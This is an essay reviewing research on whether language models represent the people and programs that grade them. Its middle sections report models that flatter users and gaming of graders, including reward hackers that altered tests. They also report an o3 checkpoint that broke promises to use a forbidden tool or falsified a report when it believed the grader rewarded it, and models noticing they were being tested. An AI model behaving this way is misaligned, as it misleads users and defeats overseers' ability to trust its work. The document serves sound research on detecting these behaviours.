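A machine that models an evaluator has to predict how she will respond to something it might do. In *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, Jiang and Wang (2026) looked for direct tests of such predictions in 113 works published since 1999. To qualify, a test had to meet three conditions: the system or the experimenter chose an action, a real person responded to it, and someone compared that response with a forecast that took the action into account.

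Recorded conversations can't replace such an experiment. In records of negotiations, people may tend to make concessions when they already expect to agree. A model trained on these records would learn that agreement follows concessions, but not whether a concession would help in a negotiation that was going badly. To find out, someone has to make concessions at random and see whether agreement follows.

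In nine of the works, the main experiment measured a person's response to an action that the system or the experimenter had chosen. Only two of these also scored a proper forecast, one about pupils using tutoring software and the other about how far people trusted a robot. Jiang and Wang checked every experiment in the 25 works on language models and found none that met all three requirements. Most of these works tested whether a model could tell what somebody currently thinks, achieve its aim, or predict what came next in a recording. Jiang and Wang's search wasn't exhaustive, and they say that the gap they found in testing doesn't show that models lack the ability.

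In one proposed experiment, a model estimates the probability that a person will accept an offer after a concession, and the probability that she will accept if the old offer is restated with reasons. The experimenter then tosses a coin to decide which message to send. If the model gave that message a 0.7 chance of acceptance, its error is (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if she accepts, and 0.49 if she refuses. The model should predict better than forecasts based on the conversation alone or the message alone. Otherwise it might only have learned that some people are agreeable, or that concessions usually work.

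An engineer who checks an ordinary reward model against people's new choices comes close to meeting Jiang and Wang's requirements. Their test would therefore show that a model can forecast a person's response to an action, but it wouldn't distinguish a mindreader from a very good behaviour-reader. To do that, the experimenter would also have to vary what the person knows, as in the experiment with the coloured glasses.

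### Does reward teach it?

A model might learn to track beliefs if doing so earns it enough reward. Sarangi and Salam (2025) tested this in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion parameters, on questions about what characters believe. A program gave the model 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for using the right format. The questions came from three collections: dialogues, stories built from templates, and stories designed to be difficult. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on every combination of these collections.

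The copies became very good at the tasks they were trained on, with accuracy on the dialogues rising from 27 to 91.5 per cent. But on a fourth collection that none of them had been trained on, they scored between 56.9 and 61.8 per cent, while the original model scored 59.2 per cent when it reasoned step by step. The copy trained on the dialogues also didn't improve at listing which characters knew a certain fact, although the dialogues and what the characters knew were the same as before. Training on the difficult stories alone reduced accuracy on the dialogues to 14.5 per cent.

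The stories built from templates gave the strangest result. A first-order question is about what someone believes, a second-order question is about what that person believes someone else believes, and so on. Each question had 15 options, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Trained on | First-order | Second-order | Third-order | Fourth-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
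| first-order only | 75.0 | 56.7 | 38.3 | 27.5 |
| fourth-order only | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |
| first- to third-order | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |

People find questions about nested beliefs harder as the order rises, and the untrained model generally did worse on higher orders too. After training on the first three orders, the model did best on the fourth, which was not in its training. If it had learned to reason about beliefs, it's unlikely that it would handle four people's beliefs better than one person's. Training on fourth-order questions alone also made it much worse at the simplest questions, which should be easy for a model that understands fourth-order beliefs. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model had learned a pattern in the templates that is more regular at higher orders. This is plausible, but they infer it without identifying the pattern.

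The reward could not prevent this. A program that checks answers gives the same point to a model that works out what Anne believes and to one that has learned where the right answer tends to occur. Reward models have the same problem when they learn from people's choices. Reward might still teach a larger model to track beliefs, or a model whose training set was so varied that no shortcut worked throughout. But a rising score on the questions used in training wouldn't show that this had happened.

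Wang and colleagues had more success with another kind of training. They used a program to simulate users with changing beliefs and goals, and gave an assistant access to these states while it wrote its replies. They then trained models to give the same replies from the conversation alone. Qwen2.5-7B gained 13 percentage points on one set of belief questions that wasn't in the training data, and a Llama model improved on all three such tests. A third model, OLMo, improved on one test and got worse on the other two. The tests differed from Sarangi and Salam's, so we can't compare the gains directly. One possible reason for their greater success is that a reply written with access to the user's state carries much more information about that state than a single point for a correct answer.

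### Looking inside the model

Different computations can produce the same answer, so some researchers have examined the computation itself. Hu and colleagues write that Jamali and colleagues reported in 2023 that the internal representations of language models carry information about true and false beliefs.

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Zhu, Zhang and Wang had models read short stories in which something changes and the main character may or may not notice. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activations could recover both what was true in the story and what the character believed. This shows that the activations contained the information, but not that the models used it. A classifier might also rely on something that merely correlates with false belief in these stories, such as a sentence saying that the character was looking the other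 way.

The researchers therefore also pushed the models' activations in the directions that the classifiers had identified, and the models' accuracy on questions about beliefs changed markedly. This is better evidence because it shows that these directions affect the answers. But the push might have changed what the models represent the character as believing, or it might only have made them favour answers that differ from the facts.

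In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Prakash, Shapira and colleagues traced the steps by which a language model works out what a character believes, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They used very simple stories. In a similar story, Ines fills a jug with milk, then Tomas fills a flask with soup, and neither can see what the other is doing. The model has to answer what Ines believes is in the jug.

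1. As the model reads, it gives each character, object and content an internal label for its place in the order. Ines, the jug and the milk are each the first of their kind, and Tomas, the flask and the soup are each the second.
2. At the word "milk", it brings together the labels for Ines, the jug and the milk. This ties the three to one another.
3. The question mentions Ines and the jug, so the model retrieves their labels and carries them to the point where it has to answer.
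4. From there it looks back for the place in the story where the same two labels occur together. It finds the place and retrieves the label "first content", but not yet the word "milk".
5. It looks back again for the word with that label, and answers "milk".

If the question is what Ines believes is in the flask, no place in the story has both her label and the flask's, and the right answer is that she doesn't know. If the story instead says that Ines can see what Tomas is doing, the model forms another label for this fact. It uses this label to look back for the information about Tomas and adds it to what it has for Ines, so the answer becomes "soup".

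The evidence for these steps comes from transplanting activations between stories. Suppose that in another story the two drinks are tea and juice, and the question is about the juice. The researchers copy the activation that should contain the label "second content" from that story into the story about Ines. If the activation contains only the label, the model should now answer "soup", the second content in Ines's story, but if it contains the word itself, the model should answer "juice". The model answers "soup" when the activation comes from before the last look back, and "juice" when it comes from after. A classifier couldn't have shown this, because it could recover the right answer from either the label or the word.

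This is strong evidence about how one model handles one kind of story. It doesn't show that the model does the same in a long conversation where nobody states who can see what, or that other models work this way. It is also unclear whether the labels represent beliefs. The model could use the first five steps just as well to answer "What did Ines put in the jug?", so they needn't involve belief. The step for who can see whom is more interesting, because it changes the answer about Ines without changing anything she or Tomas did.

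Even with this step, the model only links a person, an object and the object's contents, which is close to what Butterfill and Apperly call registration. Stories about mistaken identity could again test whether the model does more than this. Researchers could also replace Ines with a security camera that does or doesn't have Tomas in view, and ask what its recording shows is in the flask. If the model used the same labels and the same looking back to answer, it would be tracking what information has reached whom or what, with no separate way of treating Ines as someone with a mind.

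## Do current AI systems represent the people and programs that grade them?

A language model that can track what Ines believes about a flask doesn't necessarily use that ability on the person or program grading its answers. Many models give answers that their graders rate highly. Training may have kept whatever habits scored well, or the models may represent what their graders reward and act on that.

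Suppose a restaurant chain tries out different scripts for its waiters and keeps the ones that bring the largest tips. The line "excellent choice" stays in the script because diners like praise, but nothing in the script represents diners or what they like. An experienced waiter may say the same words because he can see that a diner is nervous about his order. On an ordinary evening, both approaches earn the same tips. But if the waiters heard that tonight's guests find flattery insulting, the experienced waiter would stop praising their choices, while the script would stay the same.

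If representing the grader raises a model's score, training may select that representation. Evidence that training selected a behaviour therefore doesn't count against the model representing its grader. To show that a model does represent its grader, a researcher has to show that the model contains information about the grader and that its behaviour depends on this information.

### Agreeing with the user

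Chatbots often tell users who are wrong that they are right, which researchers call sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports it in all five assistants tested, which were Claude, GPT and Llama models of the time. The assistants were more positive about an argument when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. When a user attributed John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath, an assistant that could name the real author went along with the mistake.

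Selection could explain all of these responses, even though they suit what the user seems to want. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses for 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and then estimated how well each feature predicted which response people had preferred. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed the chance that people would prefer a response by more than about 6 percentage points. Reinforcement learning on such choices could make agreement more common even if the model didn't represent anyone's wishes. However, Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so this training wasn't the only source of sycophancy.

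The researchers also tested Claude 2's reward model on responses to users who stated a misconception. It scored a response that agreed with the user higher than a plain correction 95 per cent of the time. The comparison favoured agreement, because the researchers had selected each agreeing response as the best of 4,096 attempts, while the plain corrections gave no details. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45 per cent of the time.

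Sharma and colleagues made the same reward model less favourable to sycophancy by adding an opening exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers. Its scores therefore depended partly on what the user said they wanted. But a reward model could learn to score answers by how well they fit the request without representing the person who made it.

### Who is the user?

Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted agreement as sycophancy only when a claim called for correction or resistance. They also re-examined the idea that human judges teach models to flatter. In the comparisons Sharma and colleagues had used, people preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5 per cent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent; in the rest, the two responses were equally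 agreeable. In a newer collection with judges from five countries, the figures were 15.8 and 14.3 per cent. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, which makes human judges a less convincing explanation for sycophancy.

Automated judges can also produce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the criteria rewarded responses for validating the user's views. The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model, each on criteria that emphasised either one of 20 values or its opposite, with a language model as the judge. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained on the values agreed inappropriately with 39.88 per cent of test messages, compared with 36.93 per cent for those trained on the opposites. The researchers had chosen the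 20 values because they expected them to have this effect, and values chosen at random shifted agreement in both directions.

No person judged any response during this training. The copies became more agreeable to users because a program rewarded them for it. We therefore can't infer from a chatbot's flattery that it represents its grader, since the grader may be very different from the user it flatters.

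A chatbot might still represent the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written for a particular fictional user and containing a claim that was false, disputed or impossible to verify. Putting a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A different fictional user's profile made little difference.

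A fixed habit of agreeing can't explain this result, because it would appear with any profile or none. The models must have used information about the user. But they may only have associated certain kinds of people with certain kinds of answer, and some of the effect had little to do with knowing the individual. Inappropriate agreement rose by around 2 points after a long conversation that revealed someone's personality, even when that person wasn't the user, and fell slightly after a long exchange about science and mathematics.

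Both explanations also fit the models' treatment of stubborn users. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2 per cent of messages that signalled little openness to disagreement, compared with 14.0 per cent of those that signalled a lot. They may have expected stubborn users to dislike being corrected. But human judges preferred agreeable responses more strongly when the user seemed closed to disagreement, so training could have selected this pattern directly.

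Researchers have looked for representations of the user inside a chatbot. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes an interface that shows users estimates of their own attributes, including age, gender and education, which a probe makes from the chatbot's activations. Every attribute starts as unknown, and the estimates change during the conversation. One version of the interface also lets users control the chatbot's internal model of them.

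In a user study, the probe's estimates became steadily more accurate for men during a conversation but improved little for women, whose gender and education it often got wrong. Even accurate estimates of these traits would leave out most of what matters for understanding an evaluator. A chatbot could represent that someone is 60 and has a degree without representing what she believes about the answer she is reading. The people in the study were also using the chatbot rather than grading it.

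### Reasoning about the grader

More direct evidence comes from models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya study cases where reasoning about how a task is scored or overseen goes beyond what the task describes. They borrow the term "metagaming" from tabletop games, where it means choosing a character's action using knowledge from outside the game. For example, a player who has read the rulebook might attack a troll with fire even though their character has never seen one.

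Metagaming became more common during part of the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any training for safety. In tests of whether the model would behave as its developers intended, the share of cases in which it wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. It never made this kind of remark in tests of its engineering ability, but metagaming in the broader sense increased there too. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in one test the share of cases with metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

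The model also got no better at telling tests from real use when the researchers asked it afterwards. They suggest it may have become more inclined to think about tests without getting better at recognising them.

The model was often wrong or confused about its grader. It wrote about "the evaluation" and "the training environment" as if they were the same thing, and used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably. In the five tests examined most closely, it mentioned Redwood, apparently after the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, more often than OpenAI, and seemed to use the name for almost anything connected with safety or testing. A model can also recognise a test and still misjudge what it rewards. For instance, it might recognise a test of its conduct but conclude that it should follow every instruction, when the test rewards refusing a dangerous one.

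Metagaming also occurs in ordinary use, though rarely. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.03 per cent of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT conversations. In these cases, the model never showed any awareness that it was in real use.

These errors don't settle whether the model represents its grader. The model may be responding to a mistaken idea of the grader, but Hans the horse also started tapping when Pfungst stooped to write a note, and we don't need to credit Hans with a mistaken idea of Pfungst to explain that. The model's written reasoning is better evidence than Hans's tapping, because it describes a grader and what that grader might reward. Even so, a model may write about a grader and then act for other reasons, or act on a view of the grader that it never writes down. We can test this by changing what the model believes about the grader and seeing whether its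 behaviour changes.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The simplest way to change a model's belief about what its grader rewards would be to state the grader's criteria in the prompt. But a capable model may suspect that the statement is a test. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a model learned from its prompt that graders and users wanted different things. It sided with the users because it reasoned that graders would reward that, so it was still trying to please a grader.

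The researchers, from OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, therefore used further training to give the model the belief. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, training manuals and meeting transcripts, that took a false claim for granted. One claim was that OpenAI's automated code grader gives higher scores to code that puts text in single quotation marks. In the programming language Python, single and double quotation marks do the same job, so neither is more correct. The documents described what the grader rewards but not how AI models behave, because the model might otherwise have simply imitated the behaviour.

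At first, the researchers changed models' beliefs about one authority at a time, and the method failed. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, so it should have ignored what anyone else wanted. But after reading that European law required a certain coding style, it reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that tries to please only users might write what the grader rewards because it assumes users want the same thing.

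The solution was to set the grader against another authority. One copy of the model reads that the grader rewards single quotation marks and the leadership wants double ones, and another copy reads the reverse. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, define the difference between the copies as

grader gap = rate(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − rate(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

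where G is the grader, D is the other authority, f is a feature such as single quotation marks, and the rate is how often the copy's code has that feature.

If the first copy uses single quotation marks in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap of about zero, whichever style it initially preferred.

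Percentage points can be misleading when a rate is close to 0 or 100 per cent, because the rate has little room to move. For many comparisons, the researchers therefore use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the rate divided by one minus the rate. A rise from 50 to 73 per cent and a rise from 88 to 95 per cent are both increases of about one unit on this scale.

The experiment used four authorities: the grader, the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership, and European law, represented by an invented "Digital Code Clarity Act". The researchers expected the law to have the least influence on how a model wrote code, so it served as a baseline. Each authority had a similar number of documents, with similar structure and tone, so that a model would not favor one just because its documents were more numerous or better.

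To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the model it was trained from already did.

### What changed during training

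Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, which are copies saved at different points in its training, and tested each on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favour rose from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever authority they set against the grader. The gaps between pairs of other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on the short tasks, but two of the four main sets gave mixed results.

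Later checkpoints may simply have learned more from the documents. The stable gaps between the other authorities don't completely rule this out, because a model that had always leaned towards the grader, and was indifferent between users and leadership, would show the same pattern if it became better at recalling the documents. The researchers examined this explanation and several others, and concluded that none accounted for the rise.

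In another test, which had higher stakes than the one on quotation marks, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the job only by using it. The documents for one copy of the model described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that wants honesty. The documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model broke its promise.

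| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate even before it read any documents, so reading that the grader rewards finishing made little difference. The other copy changed strikingly. It nearly always kept its promise after reading that the grader rewards honesty, even though it had also read that the leadership wanted the task finished. Promise-keeping here depended heavily on what the model believed about the grader, although it would usually look like a sign that a model has the right priorities. A second task, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report, showed a similar pattern.

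The final check used reward hackers, models that have learned to get high scores by cheating. Redwood Research had rewarded two models whenever their code passed automatic tests, and both had learned to alter the tests. Højmark and colleagues measured whether each model wrote lists in the style the grader was supposed to prefer. The average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the reward-hacking version, while for Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15. This fits Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned reward hacking more strongly.

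The larger gap suggests that the model had learned to alter tests and also, more generally, to do whatever it believed the grader rewarded. A model could learn to alter tests as a narrow trick, but nothing in the documents was about altering tests, and that trick alone wouldn't make a model write its lists differently after reading about a grader's taste.

This is the best evidence in these studies for representation over mere selection. The two copies in each comparison have the same earlier training and read matching documents, so an old habit alone can't explain why they behave differently. Their behaviour depends on what they have learned about the grader. But the rise over training comes from a single run of one model, mostly on short and simple tasks. The extra training might also have changed the copies in other ways, and they didn't always recall the documents when needed.

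### Finding the grader in the activations

The experiment shows that beliefs about the grader can affect a model's behaviour when researchers introduce them. It does not show how often a model thinks about graders without such intervention. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model, examines this during training on coding tasks. The analysis used a version that differed from the final model, and Anthropic warns that the differences could significantly change the results.

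The main tool was a natural language autoencoder, which translates a model's internal activations into short English descriptions. For each piece of work, the researchers used it to translate the activations at 50 random points in the model's text. A Claude model then read the descriptions along with the surrounding text and decided whether the activations indicated awareness of a grader that the text didn't mention.

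Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of grader awareness. In nominal awareness, the description indicates only that a grader exists. In exploitative awareness, it indicates that the model is considering how the grader will interpret what it does. The second kind is closer to modelling an evaluator, because it concerns how the work will affect whatever reads it. Most of the awareness was nominal. The exploitative kind occurred almost entirely in tasks whose graders Anthropic had classed as being at high risk of exploitation. In those tasks, both kinds became more common during training, but nominal awareness increased more.

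The translations can contain things that aren't in the activations, so the researchers checked them by a second method. They subtracted the activations for a statement that the assistant is writing code from those for a statement that it is writing code and will be graded, which gave a direction in the space of activations. Activations from work that the first method had marked as showing awareness of a grader lay further in that direction, as expected if both methods were detecting the same thing. The researchers found no sign of grader awareness with a third method, which breaks activations down into simpler features, and Anthropic suspects that this method was inadequate for such a complex concept.

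Anthropic had seen something similar a few months earlier in Claude Mythos Preview, whose *System Card* (2026) describes unstated awareness of graders as rare and presents two cases. The researchers didn't test whether the awareness affected what the model did in those cases.

Anthropic did test this in the later study. While the model worked on high-risk tasks, they steered it by pushing its activations away from the directions for grader awareness, gently enough that the text stayed coherent. The model then less often presented minor choices as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed the user's instructions. It also earned less of the reward for its behaviour. Its approach to the coding problem and most of what it wrote seemed to stay much the same, though Anthropic didn't measure this.

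Grader awareness therefore had some effect on this version of the model, but mainly on how it presented its results rather than on the work itself. Anthropic sees no sign that this is significantly harming the model's alignment.

The researchers also found little grader awareness in records of the model's work inside the company. When they rewrote some training tasks to look more like real use, the habits of presentation became less common and the reward fell, but grader awareness fell only modestly. Something else about training tasks must therefore also prompt the habits. We would expect this if selection and representation both produced the habits, with some depending on a representation of the grader and others prompted directly by the look of the task.

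### What a grader knows

The grader in the contrastive experiment was a program, so a model could represent it without attributing a mind to it, just as a person can know which coins a vending machine accepts. The belief that the grader rewards single quotation marks is about a rule, and a model could hold it without thinking that the grader likes them or could be mistaken about them.

Anthropic's high-risk tasks are more suggestive because their graders were often language models that judged behaviour. A model that announces it has followed the instructions can gain from this only if the grader reads the announcement, and an ordinary software test only runs the code. The model might therefore represent its grader as a reader who forms an impression, but it might also represent it as a program that gives extra points for certain phrases. Both would produce the same announcements, and steering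 the model away from grader awareness could reduce them in either case. This also leaves open what would make such a state about the grader at all.

The important evidence about human graders would come from changing what a grader knows or sees while keeping what she wants the same. None of these experiments did that. Sharma and colleagues asked people to choose between true and sycophantic answers without internet access, but this restriction applied to everyone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed what the model knew about the user, not what the user knew. Højmark and colleagues changed what the grader rewarded, and Anthropic changed how strongly the model represented being graded.

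A researcher could adapt the contrastive method for this purpose by giving one copy of a model documents saying that human graders look up every claim, and another copy documents saying that they work from memory. Both sets would say that the graders are equally strict and reward only correct answers. The researcher would then ask each copy how a grader is likely to mark an answer that is true but sounds wrong, such as "Reno is further west than Los Angeles."

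A copy that represented only the rule that correct answers earn rewards would predict a good mark whichever documents it had read, while a copy that represented what graders know would expect those working from memory to mark the answer wrong more often. This is the same transfer test as the one with the coloured glasses, except that the documents determine what the evaluator can find out. The researcher could also have each copy write the answer, and check whether the one that expects graders without a map explains more carefully that the coast of California runs a long way east as it goes south.

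## Are these internal states about the evaluator?

Suppose developers train a chatbot to give gardening advice, using the judgements of one evaluator, Nora. Researchers find a pattern in its activations that appears when it is writing an answer Nora would approve of. If they suppress the pattern, the chatbot writes answers she likes less. We can call this pattern the approval state, as long as the name only describes when it appears. The state might result from Nora's judgements without being about her, just as a bruise from bumping into a door isn't about the door. Philosophers disagree about what more the state would need to be about Nora.

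### The red card

John Searle would deny that the chatbot itself has any state about Nora. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines that he is locked in a room and can't read Chinese. People outside pass him sheets of Chinese writing, and he looks up the characters by shape in an English rule book to find which characters to send back. The people outside think of the sheets as stories and questions, and of what he returns as answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand any of them. A computer running a program also handles symbols only by their form, so Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

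The rule book could contain its own version of the approval state. Suppose it instructs Searle to turn a red card face up when certain characters occur often enough, and to send an answer only when the card is face up. Somebody who knows the system can see that the card is face up when Nora would approve, but Searle doesn't know that Nora exists.

Philosophers would say that the card has at most derived intentionality, which, like the meaning of a stop sign, comes from the people who use or interpret it. When Nora's sister wonders whether Nora will like a present, her thought is about Nora without anybody interpreting it, so it has original intentionality. Searle holds that whatever intentionality computers seem to have is in the minds of the people who program and use them.

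This fits a rule book better than it fits a trained network. Nobody designed the approval state, and it affected the chatbot's answers before researchers noticed it. Searle could reply that the state only correlated with Nora's approval until somebody interpreted it, as a tree's rings correlate with its age.

Searle's critics had two main replies. The systems reply is that he is only one part of the system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. The robot reply is that the program would understand if it ran in a robot with cameras and limbs. Searle answers that the cameras would only bring more symbols into the room, and that he could move the robot's arms without knowing he was doing so.

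In answering the systems reply, Searle imagines memorising the rules and assumes that if he still doesn't understand the symbols, nothing in him does. Defenders of the systems reply will deny this, because the memorised rules might support a separate understanding that he can't access. The thought experiment doesn't settle the matter, because it depends on treating Searle's own view of what he understands as decisive.

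Searle's argument is mainly about understanding, and a system may have states that are about something it doesn't understand. Searle thinks brains have original intentionality because of their specific causal powers, but he doesn't identify those powers, so we can't check whether the chatbot has them.

### What a believer would do

Daniel Dennett replaces the question about the state with a question about the whole chatbot. In *True Believers* (1981), he describes predicting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, which he calls the intentional stance. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, then predict that it will do what serves its desires if its beliefs are true. He contrasts this with predicting from physics and with predicting from a thing's design, as we do when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. For Dennett, anything whose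 behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in rich detail has beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact about whether it really has them.

To exclude trivial cases, Dennett has to require that attributing beliefs and desires to something improves our predictions of what it does. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that it won't move, but we could have predicted that anyway.

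Suppose the chatbot has learned to give advice in numbered steps, which Nora likes. One observer predicts its answers from this habit, and another predicts them by assuming that it wants her approval and has beliefs about what she likes. Both correctly predict the format of 90 out of 100 ordinary answers. Nora then mentions that she now has answers read aloud to her and finds numbered lists tiresome. Of the next 20 answers, the first observer correctly predicts the format of 4 and the second 17. Only these new answers give us a reason to attribute beliefs about Nora to the chatbot, because both observers did equally well on the ordinary ones.

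These states might still be beliefs only about what the evaluator does. In *Intentional Systems in Cognitive Ethology* (1983), Dennett distinguishes orders of intentional system. A first-order system has beliefs and desires but none about beliefs and desires, while a second-order system has beliefs about beliefs, its own or someone else's. Each higher order adds another level of beliefs about beliefs.

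| Order | What we attribute to the chatbot |
|---|---|
| zero | no beliefs, only a trained habit of writing steps |
| first | it believes that Nora will press "approve" if it writes steps |
| second | it believes that Nora thinks the steps are complete |
| third | it wants Nora to think that it believes its own advice |

An observer should attribute a higher-order belief only if it predicts something that a lower-order one doesn't. Suppose the chatbot leaves out a step that Nora has never heard of. If the chatbot believes that she thinks the list is complete, it should expect her to approve until she reads a book that mentions the step. A first-order belief that complete lists earn approval doesn't predict this change. The test with the coloured glasses has the same structure.

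A common objection is that this makes belief depend on who is doing the predicting, since an observer who could calculate the movement of every particle would never need the intentional stance. Dennett imagines Martians who can do this. They and an Earthling listen as a woman on the telephone asks her husband to bring home his boss and some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martians can predict this too, after an enormous calculation, but they are amazed that he could do it with so little work. Dennett thinks they have missed a real pattern in human behaviour. If the chatbot's answers follow such a pattern, then on his view its beliefs about Nora are as real as any others.

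On this view, the approval state matters only because it helps produce the pattern, so a developer who wants to know what a particular state is about will need another theory.

### What feedback selects

Fred Dretske begins with information. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026), his 1981 definition is that a state carries the information that something is so only if the probability that it is so is 1, given the state and certain background conditions. Other philosophers require only that the state raise the probability. Suppose the approval state is active for 50 of 100 answers, and Nora approves 45 of those 50 and 10 of the rest. The state raises the probability of her approval from 0.55 to 0.90, so it carries information about her approval only in the weaker sense.

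The information a state carries doesn't by itself explain how the state can be mistaken. Nora rejected five answers for which the state was active. Either the state misrepresented those answers, or it only indicated the kind of answer she usually approves, in which case there was no mistake. To decide which, we need to know what the state is supposed to do.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske argues that learning can give a state such a job. For the approval state, the argument goes like this:

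1. Early in training, many patterns in the network vary with the text. One of them happens to be stronger for the kind of answer that Nora approves.
2. This pattern has a small effect on what the chatbot writes next.
3. Nora prefers answers of this kind, so a reward model fitted to her choices gives them higher scores.
4. Training strengthens the connections that produced the high scores, including those through which the pattern affects the answers.
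5. The pattern now has this effect because it went with Nora's approval. Indicating her approval has become its function, and if it is active for an answer she would reject, it misrepresents that answer.

If this argument is sound, the approval state has its content because of its history, whether or not a programmer or anyone else interprets it that way.

Ruth Millikan also explains content by history, but she looks at how a state is used. Her example in *Biosemantics* (1989) is a beaver that slaps the water with its tail, which makes other beavers take cover. The splash means danger because taking cover does them good only when there is danger. This is true even if many splashes are false alarms. On her account, the approval state could be about Nora's approval even if it were quite unreliable, provided that the rest of the network's use of it had succeeded because she approved.

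Natural selection acts on random mutations, while training changes a network's weights in the direction that reduces its errors. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this difference doesn't matter, because both processes establish a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

### Approval, score or numbered steps

The fifth step above needs more support. During training, Nora's approval, high scores from the reward model, and numbered steps were all correlated. The approval state was useful because it correlated with all three, so we could just as well say that its function is to indicate a high score, or to indicate numbered steps, as to indicate Nora's approval.

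Philosophers have long had the same problem with frogs and toads. A toad snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in its surroundings are usually flies. As Goldstein and Levinstein report, Karen Neander holds that the toad's perceptual state represents something small, dark and moving. Millikan holds that it represents food, because snapping benefits the toad only if it catches food. If the toad snaps at an inedible pellet, its perception is correct according to Neander and mistaken according to Millikan.

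For the chatbot, we could start with a test that separates the three candidates. Researchers would tell the chatbot about a change in Nora or in the scoring, give it an answer to complete, and see whether the approval state becomes active.

| Situation | Nora would approve | Score would be high | Answer has numbered steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary answer in steps | yes | yes | yes |
| Nora now wants prose, but the reward model is out of date | no | yes | yes |
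| A fault gives low scores to all answers about roses, and this one is about roses | yes | no | yes |
| Nora now wants prose, the reward model has caught up, and the answer is in prose | yes | yes | no |

Each column shows a different pattern of activity. A state that is inactive only in the second situation follows Nora's approval, one that is inactive only in the third follows the score, and one that is inactive only in the fourth follows the steps. The researchers would have to check that the chatbot had taken in each change, for example by asking it what Nora now prefers. They could also use documents to change the chatbot's beliefs, as in the contrastive-belief experiment.

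This experiment would show what the state responds to now, which would explain a lot about how the chatbot works. But for Dretske and Millikan, what a state is about depends on what happened during learning. A toad doesn't acquire a state about pellets just by snapping at them in a laboratory. So to find out what the chatbot's state is about, the researchers would also have to vary the training.

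They could train one copy of the chatbot with a Nora who always wants steps, and another with a Nora whose preference depends on circumstances described in the prompt: steps when she is in the garden with her phone, prose when she is reading in the evening, a drawing when she has forgotten her glasses. In the second copy, a state that only detected steps would often lead to low scores. Training would favour a state that tracked her approval across all these circumstances, which would give us better reason to say that the state's function is to indicate approval. A long list of rules linking circumstances to formats would score as well, at least until the circumstances became too varied to list.

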